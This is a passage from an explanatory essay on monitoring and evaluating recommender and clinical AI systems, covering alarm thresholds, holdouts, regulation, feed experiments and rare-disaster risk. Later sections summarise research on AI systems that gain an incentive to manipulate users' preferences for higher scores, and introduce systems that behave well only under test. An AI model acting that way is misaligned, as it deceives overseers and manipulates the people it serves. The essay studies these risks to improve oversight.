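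An ordinary significance test repeated every week works less well than a cumulative sum. Testing each week's 100 cases at the 5% level means sounding an alarm at five or more harms. With the harm rate still at 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The network could wait for six harms instead, which would cause a false alarm about every 65 weeks but take nearly five weeks on average to detect a doubling of the harm rate. The cumulative sum with a threshold of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects a doubling sooner, because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. Testing all the data so far each week also raises the false alarm rate, just as repeated looks at a trial do.

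The cumulative sum depends on an accurate normal rate. The score tends to climb whenever more than about 2.9% of cases are harmful, so if the normal rate were actually 3%, the alarm would keep sounding even though nothing had changed. It would also sound if the clinics began treating sicker patients. When the network tracks outcomes, it can adjust for this by replacing the fixed 2% rate with each patient's expected risk.

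### When success looks like failure

Most monitoring of prediction models checks whether the predictions come true. This can be badly misleading when people act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital installs an alert for patients who are about to deteriorate. Of every 100 patients it flags, 30 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 from deteriorating, so 10 still do. The alert appears to be right 10% of the time, although it would have been right 30% of the time if staff had ignored it.

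An engineer who knew only the 10% figure might conclude that the model had drifted and withdraw it, and the hospital would lose an alert that saves 20 of every 100 patients flagged. Retraining the model on the new records could be just as harmful. Because flagged patients usually recover in those records, as asthma patients did in the pneumonia data, the new model might stop flagging patients like them.

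### When a prediction causes the harm it predicts

A model can predict accurately and still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it starts treating only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

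With invented numbers, six-month survival might look like this:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 survive | 60 of 100 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Here the AUC rises because 20 more people died, all of whom the model had predicted would die.

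van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC means harm. Their result covers a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
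| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital alert belongs in the bottom row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. Hospitals have usually treated some patients and not others, so operators can't use the table to diagnose most real systems. But it shows that an operator can't judge from accuracy alone whether a model is helping.

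Calibration, another common check, doesn't solve this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it rates at 30% risk have the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it to choose treatments has not changed the outcomes. A hospital that takes steady calibration as proof of success may therefore have a model that makes no difference.

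Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If that group included people who have had stem-cell transplants, as it might, their survival could get worse because they never receive ECMO, and the hospital wouldn't find out if ECMO improved enough to save them. Even when a patient would have died anyway, the hospital learns nothing about whether the treatment works. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the patient died.

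### Keeping a small holdout

A holdout can separate these cases. The hospital keeps running the model for everyone but hides the alert for a random 5% of the patients the model flags. Those patients receive the usual care, and the hospital compares them with the flagged patients whose alerts staff can see.

| Deteriorated, alert shown | Deteriorated, alert hidden | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
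| 10% | 30% | The alert is preventing harm |
| 10% | 10% | The alert makes no difference |
| 30% | 20% | The response to the alert is doing harm |

Someone who sees only the alerts that staff received can't tell the first two rows apart. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would treat a random 5% of patients as it did before it had the model. It would soon see that patients with fast-growing tumours live longer when nobody follows the model's advice.

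If the true rates are 10% and 30%, about 42 hidden alerts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 12% to 10%, would take about 2,200. A small holdout therefore detects large benefits and harms quickly but may take years to detect modest ones.

A continuing holdout measures what would happen if the operator switched the recommender off today, which may differ from what happened before anyone had it. Suppose that in the original trial, treatment failed for 6% of patients without the recommender and 5% with it. Two years later, the figures are 7% and 5.5%. The recommender's effect appears to have grown from 1 percentage point to 1.5, but patients are doing worse in both groups. One possible reason is that clinicians have lost the habit of working without the recommender. The operator should report the failure rate in each group as well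 as the difference between them.

Hiding alerts can also harm patients. If the alert prevents deterioration in 20 of every 100 patients flagged, hiding 42 alerts means that about eight people deteriorate unnecessarily. A hospital that already has good evidence of this benefit shouldn't keep withholding the alert just to confirm it. A holdout is much easier to justify when the benefit is uncertain, the possible harm is minor and reversible, or the recommender is a feed whose users can do without it.

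The hospital can keep some comparison with less risk. When an update arrives, it can give a random half of patients the new version and the other half the old one, so that alerts still cover everyone. It can also hide alerts only for borderline patients. Neither option measures the benefit of the whole system, but either could reveal that the system is getting worse.

### What teams monitor in practice

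*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described what they monitored, and they talked through real incidents.

Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked their models' predictions, but those in only four tracked outcomes, such as sales or customer satisfaction. The most common failures involved data. At one company, a faulty filter excluded a quarter of the data for a few months, by one participant's estimate, before anyone noticed. Much of the checking was informal, and one participant called colleagues "our monitoring tool".

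The teams generally knew that outcomes mattered, and they gave practical reasons for neglecting them:

- Outcomes arrived too late to be useful.
- The effect of any one change was small, and the model and the market kept changing at the same time, so nobody could say what had caused a rise or fall.
- The product had no way to collect customers' feedback.
- The system's own actions hid what would have happened otherwise.
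- Building new models took priority over running expensive experiments that would probably find small effects.

A holdout addresses the second and fourth of these problems. Teams in two sessions used holdouts, and one of those teams made predictions for some of its traffic but didn't act on them. Teams in two other sessions said they couldn't withhold the system's actions because of regulation or business risk.

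These teams don't represent the whole industry. Leest and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, and none came from a hospital or a social media company. People who volunteer to discuss monitoring may well do more of it than average, which would make their neglect of outcomes more worrying.

To avoid false alarms, one team in the study treated a shift as important only when several signals changed together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions also changed. This works well for broken data, but not for deaths or other serious outcomes, which deserve investigation even if every other signal looks normal.

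### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The monitoring must show whether the systems still comply with the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 72 does not mention comparing a system with an alternative, so a provider could probably comply without learning whether its system does more good than harm.

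Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

The starting date for the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act is confusing. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, which includes some systems for courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, so the monitoring duty may have started on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the duty already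 applies to AI in products covered by those other laws.

That reading fits the text, but the duty has little practical effect yet because the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Systems already on the market when the main rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

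The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI medical devices, said in draft guidance in January 2025 that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency has also asked manufacturers and hospitals what they monitor, what triggers a response and how they combine expert review with automated checks.

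A manufacturer that plans to update a device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes and how the company will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the company can then make those changes to an approved device without another application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published nonbinding recommendations for such plans in August 2025.

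An FDA discussion paper (2026) considers devices that use generative AI, such as language models. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

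This trade would be sensible only if somebody measured outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Lunde found studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions, for only three of the 1,357 devices. The search could have missed unpublished work, but it would have to have missed a great many studies to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way.

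### Deciding in advance how to respond

Monitoring is useful only if someone has the authority to act on the problems it detects. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a plan by ECRI, an American non-profit, to help the FDA track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals buying such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

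The clinic network's plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A required input is missing from 5% of records for an hour | Engineer on call | Turn off the affected advice immediately |
| Harm score reaches 3 | Clinical safety lead | Review the recent harms within two days |
| Harm score reaches 4 | Medical director | Return to the previous version the same day, then investigate |
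| A death that the advice may have caused | Medical director | Suspend that kind of advice and report the death |

Each decision-maker should be a named person with a deputy, and shouldn't need permission from whoever is responsible for sales or usage. The plan should also specify who can turn the recommender back on and what evidence they need. Otherwise, someone may give in to pressure to restore a popular recommender before anyone knows what went wrong.

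The investigation should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as faulty data, a change in the graders' standard, sicker patients or a recent update. Comparing how predictions changed across groups can also help find the cause. In one incident described to Leest and colleagues, predictions shifted in every group of customers, though in different ways. That suggested an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in a system the model relied on.

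Before switching back, the team should save the failing version, its settings and its logs, which investigators will need to reproduce the fault. Under the EU's rules on serious incidents, a provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause.

Switching back is easier if the operator introduces updates gradually. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how the Montreal Heart Institute introduced a model that estimates how well the heart pumps. The model first ran in silent mode, producing results that clinicians didn't use. The hospital then showed clinicians the results and monitored the model's use. An operator can introduce each new version of a recommender the same way and keep the old one running until there is evidence that the new one works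 well.

The operator also needs to practise switching back. An old version may no longer work with the current records, and a paper procedure is little help if half the staff have never used it. The network could switch one clinic back for a morning every three months, at a quiet time and with extra staff, and record how long it takes and what goes wrong. If the clinic can't manage a quiet morning without the recommender, the network needs to fix that before an alarm means switching all its clinics back at once.

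## Effects on society and over time that user-level tests miss

Researchers who randomise users normally assume that giving one person the recommender doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It holds for most drugs, but not for vaccines, which also protect unvaccinated people. It is less likely to hold for recommenders, because their users talk to each other, compete with each other and write the posts that other users see.

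*Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (Rohde, 2024) gives the example of a person with two accounts who uses both versions of a recommender. Such mixing usually makes the difference between the test groups look too small, though competition can make it look too large.

### Competing for the same jobs

Suppose 2,000 people are competing for 1,000 jobs, and employers fill every job, so half of the jobseekers find work. An employment office then gives a job recommender to a random 1,000 of them, who apply sooner than everyone else. In that group 55% find work, compared with 45% of the control group, so the test shows a gain of 10 percentage points. But if the office gives the recommender to everyone, there are still only 1,000 jobs, and 50% of people find work, as before.

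Let $\bar{Y}(s)$ be the share of all jobseekers who find work when a share $s$ of them have the recommender. The office wants to know

$$\bar{Y}(1) - \bar{Y}(0) = 50\% - 50\% = 0.$$

The test instead compared two groups while $s$ was one half. Five points of the 10-point difference were jobs that the first group gained, and the other five were those same jobs lost by the control group.

A smaller test would not solve this. The table assumes that someone with the recommender is always 55/45 times as likely to find work as someone without it.

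| Share with the recommender | In work, with it | In work, without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 61% | 49.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

When only 20 people have the recommender, they take about two jobs from the other 1,980 people. The control group looks unharmed, and the recommender looks even better than it did in the larger test.

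A good job recommender might fill vacancies that would have stayed empty, or match people to jobs they keep for longer. The office can check for both by counting filled vacancies and measuring how long jobs last across the whole area.

Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured this kind of competition in an experiment in France, published in 2013, that offered job-search help to young, educated jobseekers. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each local area would get the offer, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare people without help in areas where many others had it with people in areas where nobody did. The programme helped participants find stable jobs at first, but partly by making it harder for jobseekers who were left out to find them, especially where jobs were scarce. Its overall benefit seemed very small.

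### Randomising whole towns and networks

If people affect only others in their own town, the evaluator can assign the recommender to whole towns instead of individuals. The evaluator would then see that the job recommender creates no jobs by comparing towns where everyone has it with towns where nobody does. Adding towns where half the jobseekers have it, as Crépon and colleagues did, also shows who gains and who loses.

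This greatly reduces precision, as randomising clinicians does. Suppose the office has 200,000 jobseekers, half of whom find work, and the correlation between outcomes within an area is 0.01.

| What the office randomises | Number of units | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 200,000 | ±0.4 points |
| Towns of 1,000 jobseekers | 200 | ±1.5 points |
| Regions of 10,000 jobseekers | 20 | ±4.4 points |

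The test of individuals would still be the worst choice here, because it would show a gain of 10 points, give or take 0.4, when the true effect of giving everyone the recommender is zero. Pairing similar towns, as with clinics, would recover some of the lost precision. The office should also choose areas that few people commute between, because a jobseeker who takes a job in the next town spreads the effect to that town.

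Social networks have no clear boundaries, so evaluators have to divide users into clusters with as few friendships as possible between clusters. Suppose a recommender that suggests local events raises a user's wellbeing by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Users also invite their friends to the events, so each person, with or without the recommender, gains another point for every 10% of their friends who have it. Giving it to everyone would raise wellbeing by 12 points.

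If the evaluator randomises individuals, about half of each person's friends have the recommender. Both groups gain 5 points from their friends, so the test measures only the 2-point direct effect. If the evaluator instead randomises clusters that contain 80% of each person's friends, 90% of a person's friends have the recommender in the clusters that receive it, compared with 10% in the other clusters. The measured effect is then 10 points, much closer to the full effect of 12.

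An evaluator can study effects on a whole country, such as a change in how its politicians campaign, only by comparing countries. There are few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

### What people learn to post

A feed's ranking also affects what people write. In a November commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have focused too much on whether a feed changes its readers' beliefs. Ranking shows some messages to more people, those who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everybody. Short experiments could therefore find small effects on readers' beliefs even if the feed is seriously damaging the supply of information.

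An ordinary test can't detect how a new ranking changes what people post, because people who post get nearly all their likes from users outside the test and have no reason to change. Suppose 10% of the posts on a platform are hostile, and a new ranking gives each hostile post 2.25 times as much exposure as any other post. After launch, people learn that hostility gets attention, and within a year 20% of posts are hostile.

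| Hostile share of what people see | New ranking | Chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test before launch | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Holdout a year after launch | 36% | 20% | 16 points |
| A year after launch, against before | 36% | 10% | 26 points |

Even a permanent holdout misses much of the damage, because the people in it see a chronological feed full of posts written for the new ranking. The last row gives the full effect in this example, though real before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. A better method would be to launch the ranking in randomly chosen language communities, because most people who post are in the same community as most of their readers.

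Clementson's mechanism is plausible, but a commentary does not test it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people, those people wrote fewer toxic posts, but they may have had less to get angry about. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, studies inside and outside Facebook found that ranking posts by how likely people are to share them leads to more divisive content. That could be because the feed selects divisive posts or because people write more of them. A platform could separate these explanations by showing the calm posts of randomly chosen users to a larger audience for a few months and checking whether those users wrote more calm posts than a control group did.

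### Using a product and wishing it didn't exist

People's choices can also hide a harm. If all your friends use an app, quitting on your own may make you worse off, even if you would all be better off without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could later make a real offer at a random price, which would go ahead only if it fitted the student's answers.

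| Average value of four weeks' access, among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student gives it up | $55 | $47 |
| The student gives it up after the researchers ask other participants to do so | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university give it up together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. The difference between the two figures is the cost of being left out. If $u(1)$ is how a student feels about using TikTok while others use it, and $u(0)$ is how they feel about going without it while others use it, both measured against a campus with no TikTok, then

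$$u(1) - u(0) = 55 \quad\text{and}\quad u(1) = -24, \quad\text{so}\quad u(0) = -79.$$

Using TikTok can be bad for a student, but being the only one without it can be much worse. An experiment that paid individual students to leave would suggest that TikTok was worth $55 to them. Yet when the averages include students who didn't use the apps, students would have paid $43 to remove TikTok and $9 to remove Instagram, which is more than users alone would have paid.

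These figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers promised to deactivate everyone's accounts only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a more detailed account of the same experiment, reports that participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. A simpler question, whether users would prefer a world without the platform, also gave different results. For TikTok, only 33% of users said they would, although 60% put a negative value on its existence at their university. For Instagram, 57% said they would, while 46% put a negative value on it.

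The students could also have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed clearly positive. A general dislike of technology is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The experiment measured the value of entire platforms, including messages from friends, so it can't show how much of the trap comes from the recommender. To find out, an evaluator could randomly assign whole universities to different feeds. Asking individual users to choose a feed would not be enough, because each would choose while their friends' habits stayed the same.

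### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The effect of a feed may also depend on what people used before. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because users could choose either feed in the app. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 had used the chronological one.

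The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives each change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their existing feed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
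| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of those in the second are. The 4.7-point shift in priorities, towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, is estimated from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points. Testing many opinions can produce false alarms, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

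Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

A real reversal is unlikely. The published p-value implies that switching the algorithm off changed people's priorities by −1.2 to +3.1 points. A reversal of 4.7 points is well outside that range.

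The accounts people followed probably explain part of this. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. They would then have kept seeing those activists after switching back, because a chronological feed shows posts from accounts the person follows. Gauthier and colleagues checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never left the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to this share.

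People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to what they see. They were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't measure everything that led people to choose one feed over the other. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to a feed when they join, then switch a random subset of them months later.

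### Is a change of opinion a harm?

Someone who thinks politicians neglect crime and immigration might call the shift on X an improvement, while someone else might call it propaganda. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured people's opinions and not whether they came to believe more false things. It also found no significant effect on people's life satisfaction. The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, because it reflects whom people already follow and who posts most often.

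Someone can argue that the shift was harmful without taking a political side. One argument is that the algorithm replaced reporting with activism, which might leave people less well informed, and a test of factual knowledge could show whether it does. Another is that a company shouldn't influence people's politics without telling them, though anyone who argues this should check that they would still object if the shift had gone the other way. A small shift might also matter in a close election even if it does little to any one user, although the researchers didn't measure votes. An evaluator should report the size and direction of the shift separately from any judgement that it was bad.

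### An experiment on a moving platform

The best-known earlier experiment only switched the algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta during the 2020 American election and moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) gives the total sample as about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

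The 2020 experiment doesn't show what would have happened if participants had never had the algorithm, because they had already used it, some probably for years. Switching off X's algorithm had no clear effect on attitudes either. Many people still took the 2020 result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

Facebook also changed its algorithm during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes, some meant to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than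 of the chronological one.

If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and affected only the algorithmic feed, then without them the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about 22% smaller than the chronological feed's, because $0.591/0.76 \approx 0.78$. The algorithm would still have shown proportionally less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have been roughly half as large. This calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the election.

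Some of the changes also ended before the experiment did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. For example, on 30 November Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, then started again after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The control group therefore had several different algorithms in three months.

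According to Jackson, the original researchers stand by their methods and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. In their paper, they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed this widely.

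The randomisation was still sound, so the experiment gives a fair comparison with the algorithm as it ran during those months, but Bagchi and colleagues are right that it can't show how the usual algorithm compares. Their criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. Researchers could prevent this problem by requiring the operator to log every change to the ranking and comparing the results before and after each major change.

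Three months may also be too short to detect an effect that builds up. Suppose a feed makes people 0.02 standard deviations more hostile to their opponents over three months. An experiment with a margin of error of 0.03 would probably miss this. If the same increase were added every three months, the total after ten years would be 0.8 standard deviations, but if each increase faded before the next, the total would stay tiny. A short experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and early outcomes may not predict which will happen, so the operator would have to keep some people on the comparator for years.

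### When the recommender changes what people want

Judging a feed by people's own preferences becomes difficult if the feed changes those preferences. Suppose a recommender shows mostly celebrity gossip, while the chronological feed it replaces shows mostly local news, and people rate each feed out of 10.

| Who is judging | Gossip feed | News feed |
|---|---|---|
| People before the experiment | 3 | 7 |
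| People after a year of gossip | 9 | 4 |
| People after a year of news | 3 | 8 |

In a randomised comparison, people given the recommender's gossip feed rate it 9 at the end, and people given a news feed rate theirs 8, so the recommender scores higher. By the standards people had at the start, it scores 4 points lower. Each group now thinks its own feed is much better, and a larger sample would not resolve that disagreement.

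In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that a system trained as if people's preferences were fixed can have an incentive to change them, because people who are easier to please give it higher scores. They compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for and found that each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use.

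The simplest proposal is to judge a recommender by the preferences people had before they used it. This protects them from manipulation, but it counts any change of taste against the recommender, even when someone discovers a kind of music they come to love. Using their later preferences allows tastes to develop, but it rewards a recommender for making people easy to satisfy. Adding up how satisfied people are at each moment has the same weakness, because years of easy approval could outweigh the few bad weeks it took to change their preferences.

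Evaluators could instead use the preferences people would have developed without the recommender, which a control group lets them estimate on average. In the example, those preferences favour the news feed. But the news feed also shaped its readers' tastes, and it isn't obvious why its influence should count as the natural one. Evaluators could avoid choosing between the two sets of preferences by accepting a change only if everyone would approve of it both before and after, under either feed. But this rule would also block many good changes, because at least one person would nearly always have objected beforehand.

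People's earlier preferences probably deserve the most weight when a recommender changes their values without being asked to. Somebody who installs an app to learn Spanish or stop smoking has already approved of the change, but opening a feed to see friends' photographs doesn't mean agreeing to become more interested in gossip or angrier about politics. An operator could describe the likely change to new users and ask whether they want it, then ask again a year later. If people object beforehand and approve only afterwards, the operator shouldn't count their approval as evidence of benefit.

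## Rare disasters and systems that behave differently under test

The methods described so far all rely on what has already happened, so they give little warning of a disaster too rare to have happened yet, or of a system that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

### A bad bet with a good record

Suppose each use of a recommender brings a gain of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 2 million. The expected result is $1 - 0.000001 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = -1$ per use, so nobody should use it, even though its record will probably look excellent for a long time.

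| Uses | Chance that nothing has gone wrong | Total if nothing has gone wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | +10,000 | −10,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | +100,000 | −100,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | +1 million | −1 million |
| 3 million | 5% | +3 million | −3 million |

If a recommender causes an average of one disaster per million uses, an organisation that uses it 100,000 times a year would wait ten years on average for the first disaster. A manager who runs it for three years has a 74% chance of seeing none.

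A record of 100,000 uses without a disaster is weak evidence that a recommender is safe. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the recommender is equally likely to have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each use or no chance at all. After those 100,000 uses, the probability that it carries the risk has fallen only from 50% to 47.5%. The recommender's benefits and expected harms are equal if the chance of disaster is one in 2 million per use. By the rule of three, it would take 6 million uses without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the true chance is no higher.

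Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it into steps that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a patient dies only if the recommender suggests a lethal dose (1 prescription in 10,000), the clinician misses it (1 time in 10) and the pharmacist also misses it (1 time in 10). Multiplying these gives one death in a million prescriptions. But that assumes the pharmacist's mistakes are independent of the recommender's. If the pharmacist checks doses with the same model and therefore misses nine out of ten of these errors, the risk is nine in a million.

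### One model advising everyone

Shared mistakes matter even more when one model advises a whole country. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 100 patients a year and give 1% of them a harmful prescription. If the doctors err independently, they harm about 1,000 patients every year, with little variation.

Now suppose all the doctors follow one model, which has a 1% chance each year of receiving a faulty update that harms every patient. The average is still 1,000 a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody is harmed, and in the other year 100,000 people are. Hospitals could probably treat 1,000 injured patients over a year, but they couldn't treat 100,000 at once.

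If a faulty update would affect every patient at once, a year with 100,000 patients counts as one trial. After ten years without a failure, the yearly chance of a faulty update could still be as high as 26%. Real failures usually affect only some patients, but even a weak correlation between outcomes removes most of the information a large sample would otherwise provide. By the design-effect formula for clustered trials, a million uses with a correlation of 0.01 contain about as much information as 100 independent ones.

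Introducing updates gradually helps if a fault shows up quickly. Using different models in different regions helps with slower faults, but competing products may be built on the same underlying model, so buyers should ask which model each product uses.

### When sampling and correction are enough

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which rare disasters are not a concern. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, sample its decisions and correct it.

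Let $d$ be the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can act on what they have learned. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than roughly

$$d\,k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always does what people want. If $d = 1$ and $k = 100$, that is about 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is only 0.01 per decision. But if $d$ is 2 million, as in the bad bet, the formula allows losses far greater than anything the recommender could gain. The important quantity is $dk$, the total damage possible before anyone corrects the system.

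Christiano argues only informally that neural networks can reach this goal, and his argument assumes that developers can tell good decisions from bad ones.

| Recommender | What one bad recommendation can do | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Waste an evening | Low |
| Job vacancies | Waste an application | Low |
| Feed, for most adults | Waste a few minutes | Low for each post, perhaps not for the whole feed |
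| Feed, for a suicidal teenager | Contribute to a death | High |
| Clinical advice about colds | Lead to a needless medicine | Low |
| Clinical advice about drug doses | Kill someone | High |
| Bail risk score | Lead to a violent crime or a needless detention | High |

One product can belong to both groups, so it makes sense to classify kinds of advice instead of whole products. An evaluator can also estimate how much damage would occur before the problem is corrected. The clinic network in the monitoring example takes about four weeks to notice that harmful advice has risen from 2% to 4%. If it has 5,000 consultations a week, clinicians receive about 400 extra pieces of harmful advice in that time. That may be tolerable if the advice is to give a useless cough medicine, but not if it is to give a lethal dose.

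A recommender can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand. A feed that slowly changes what people post could cause this kind of decline even if no single post matters.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

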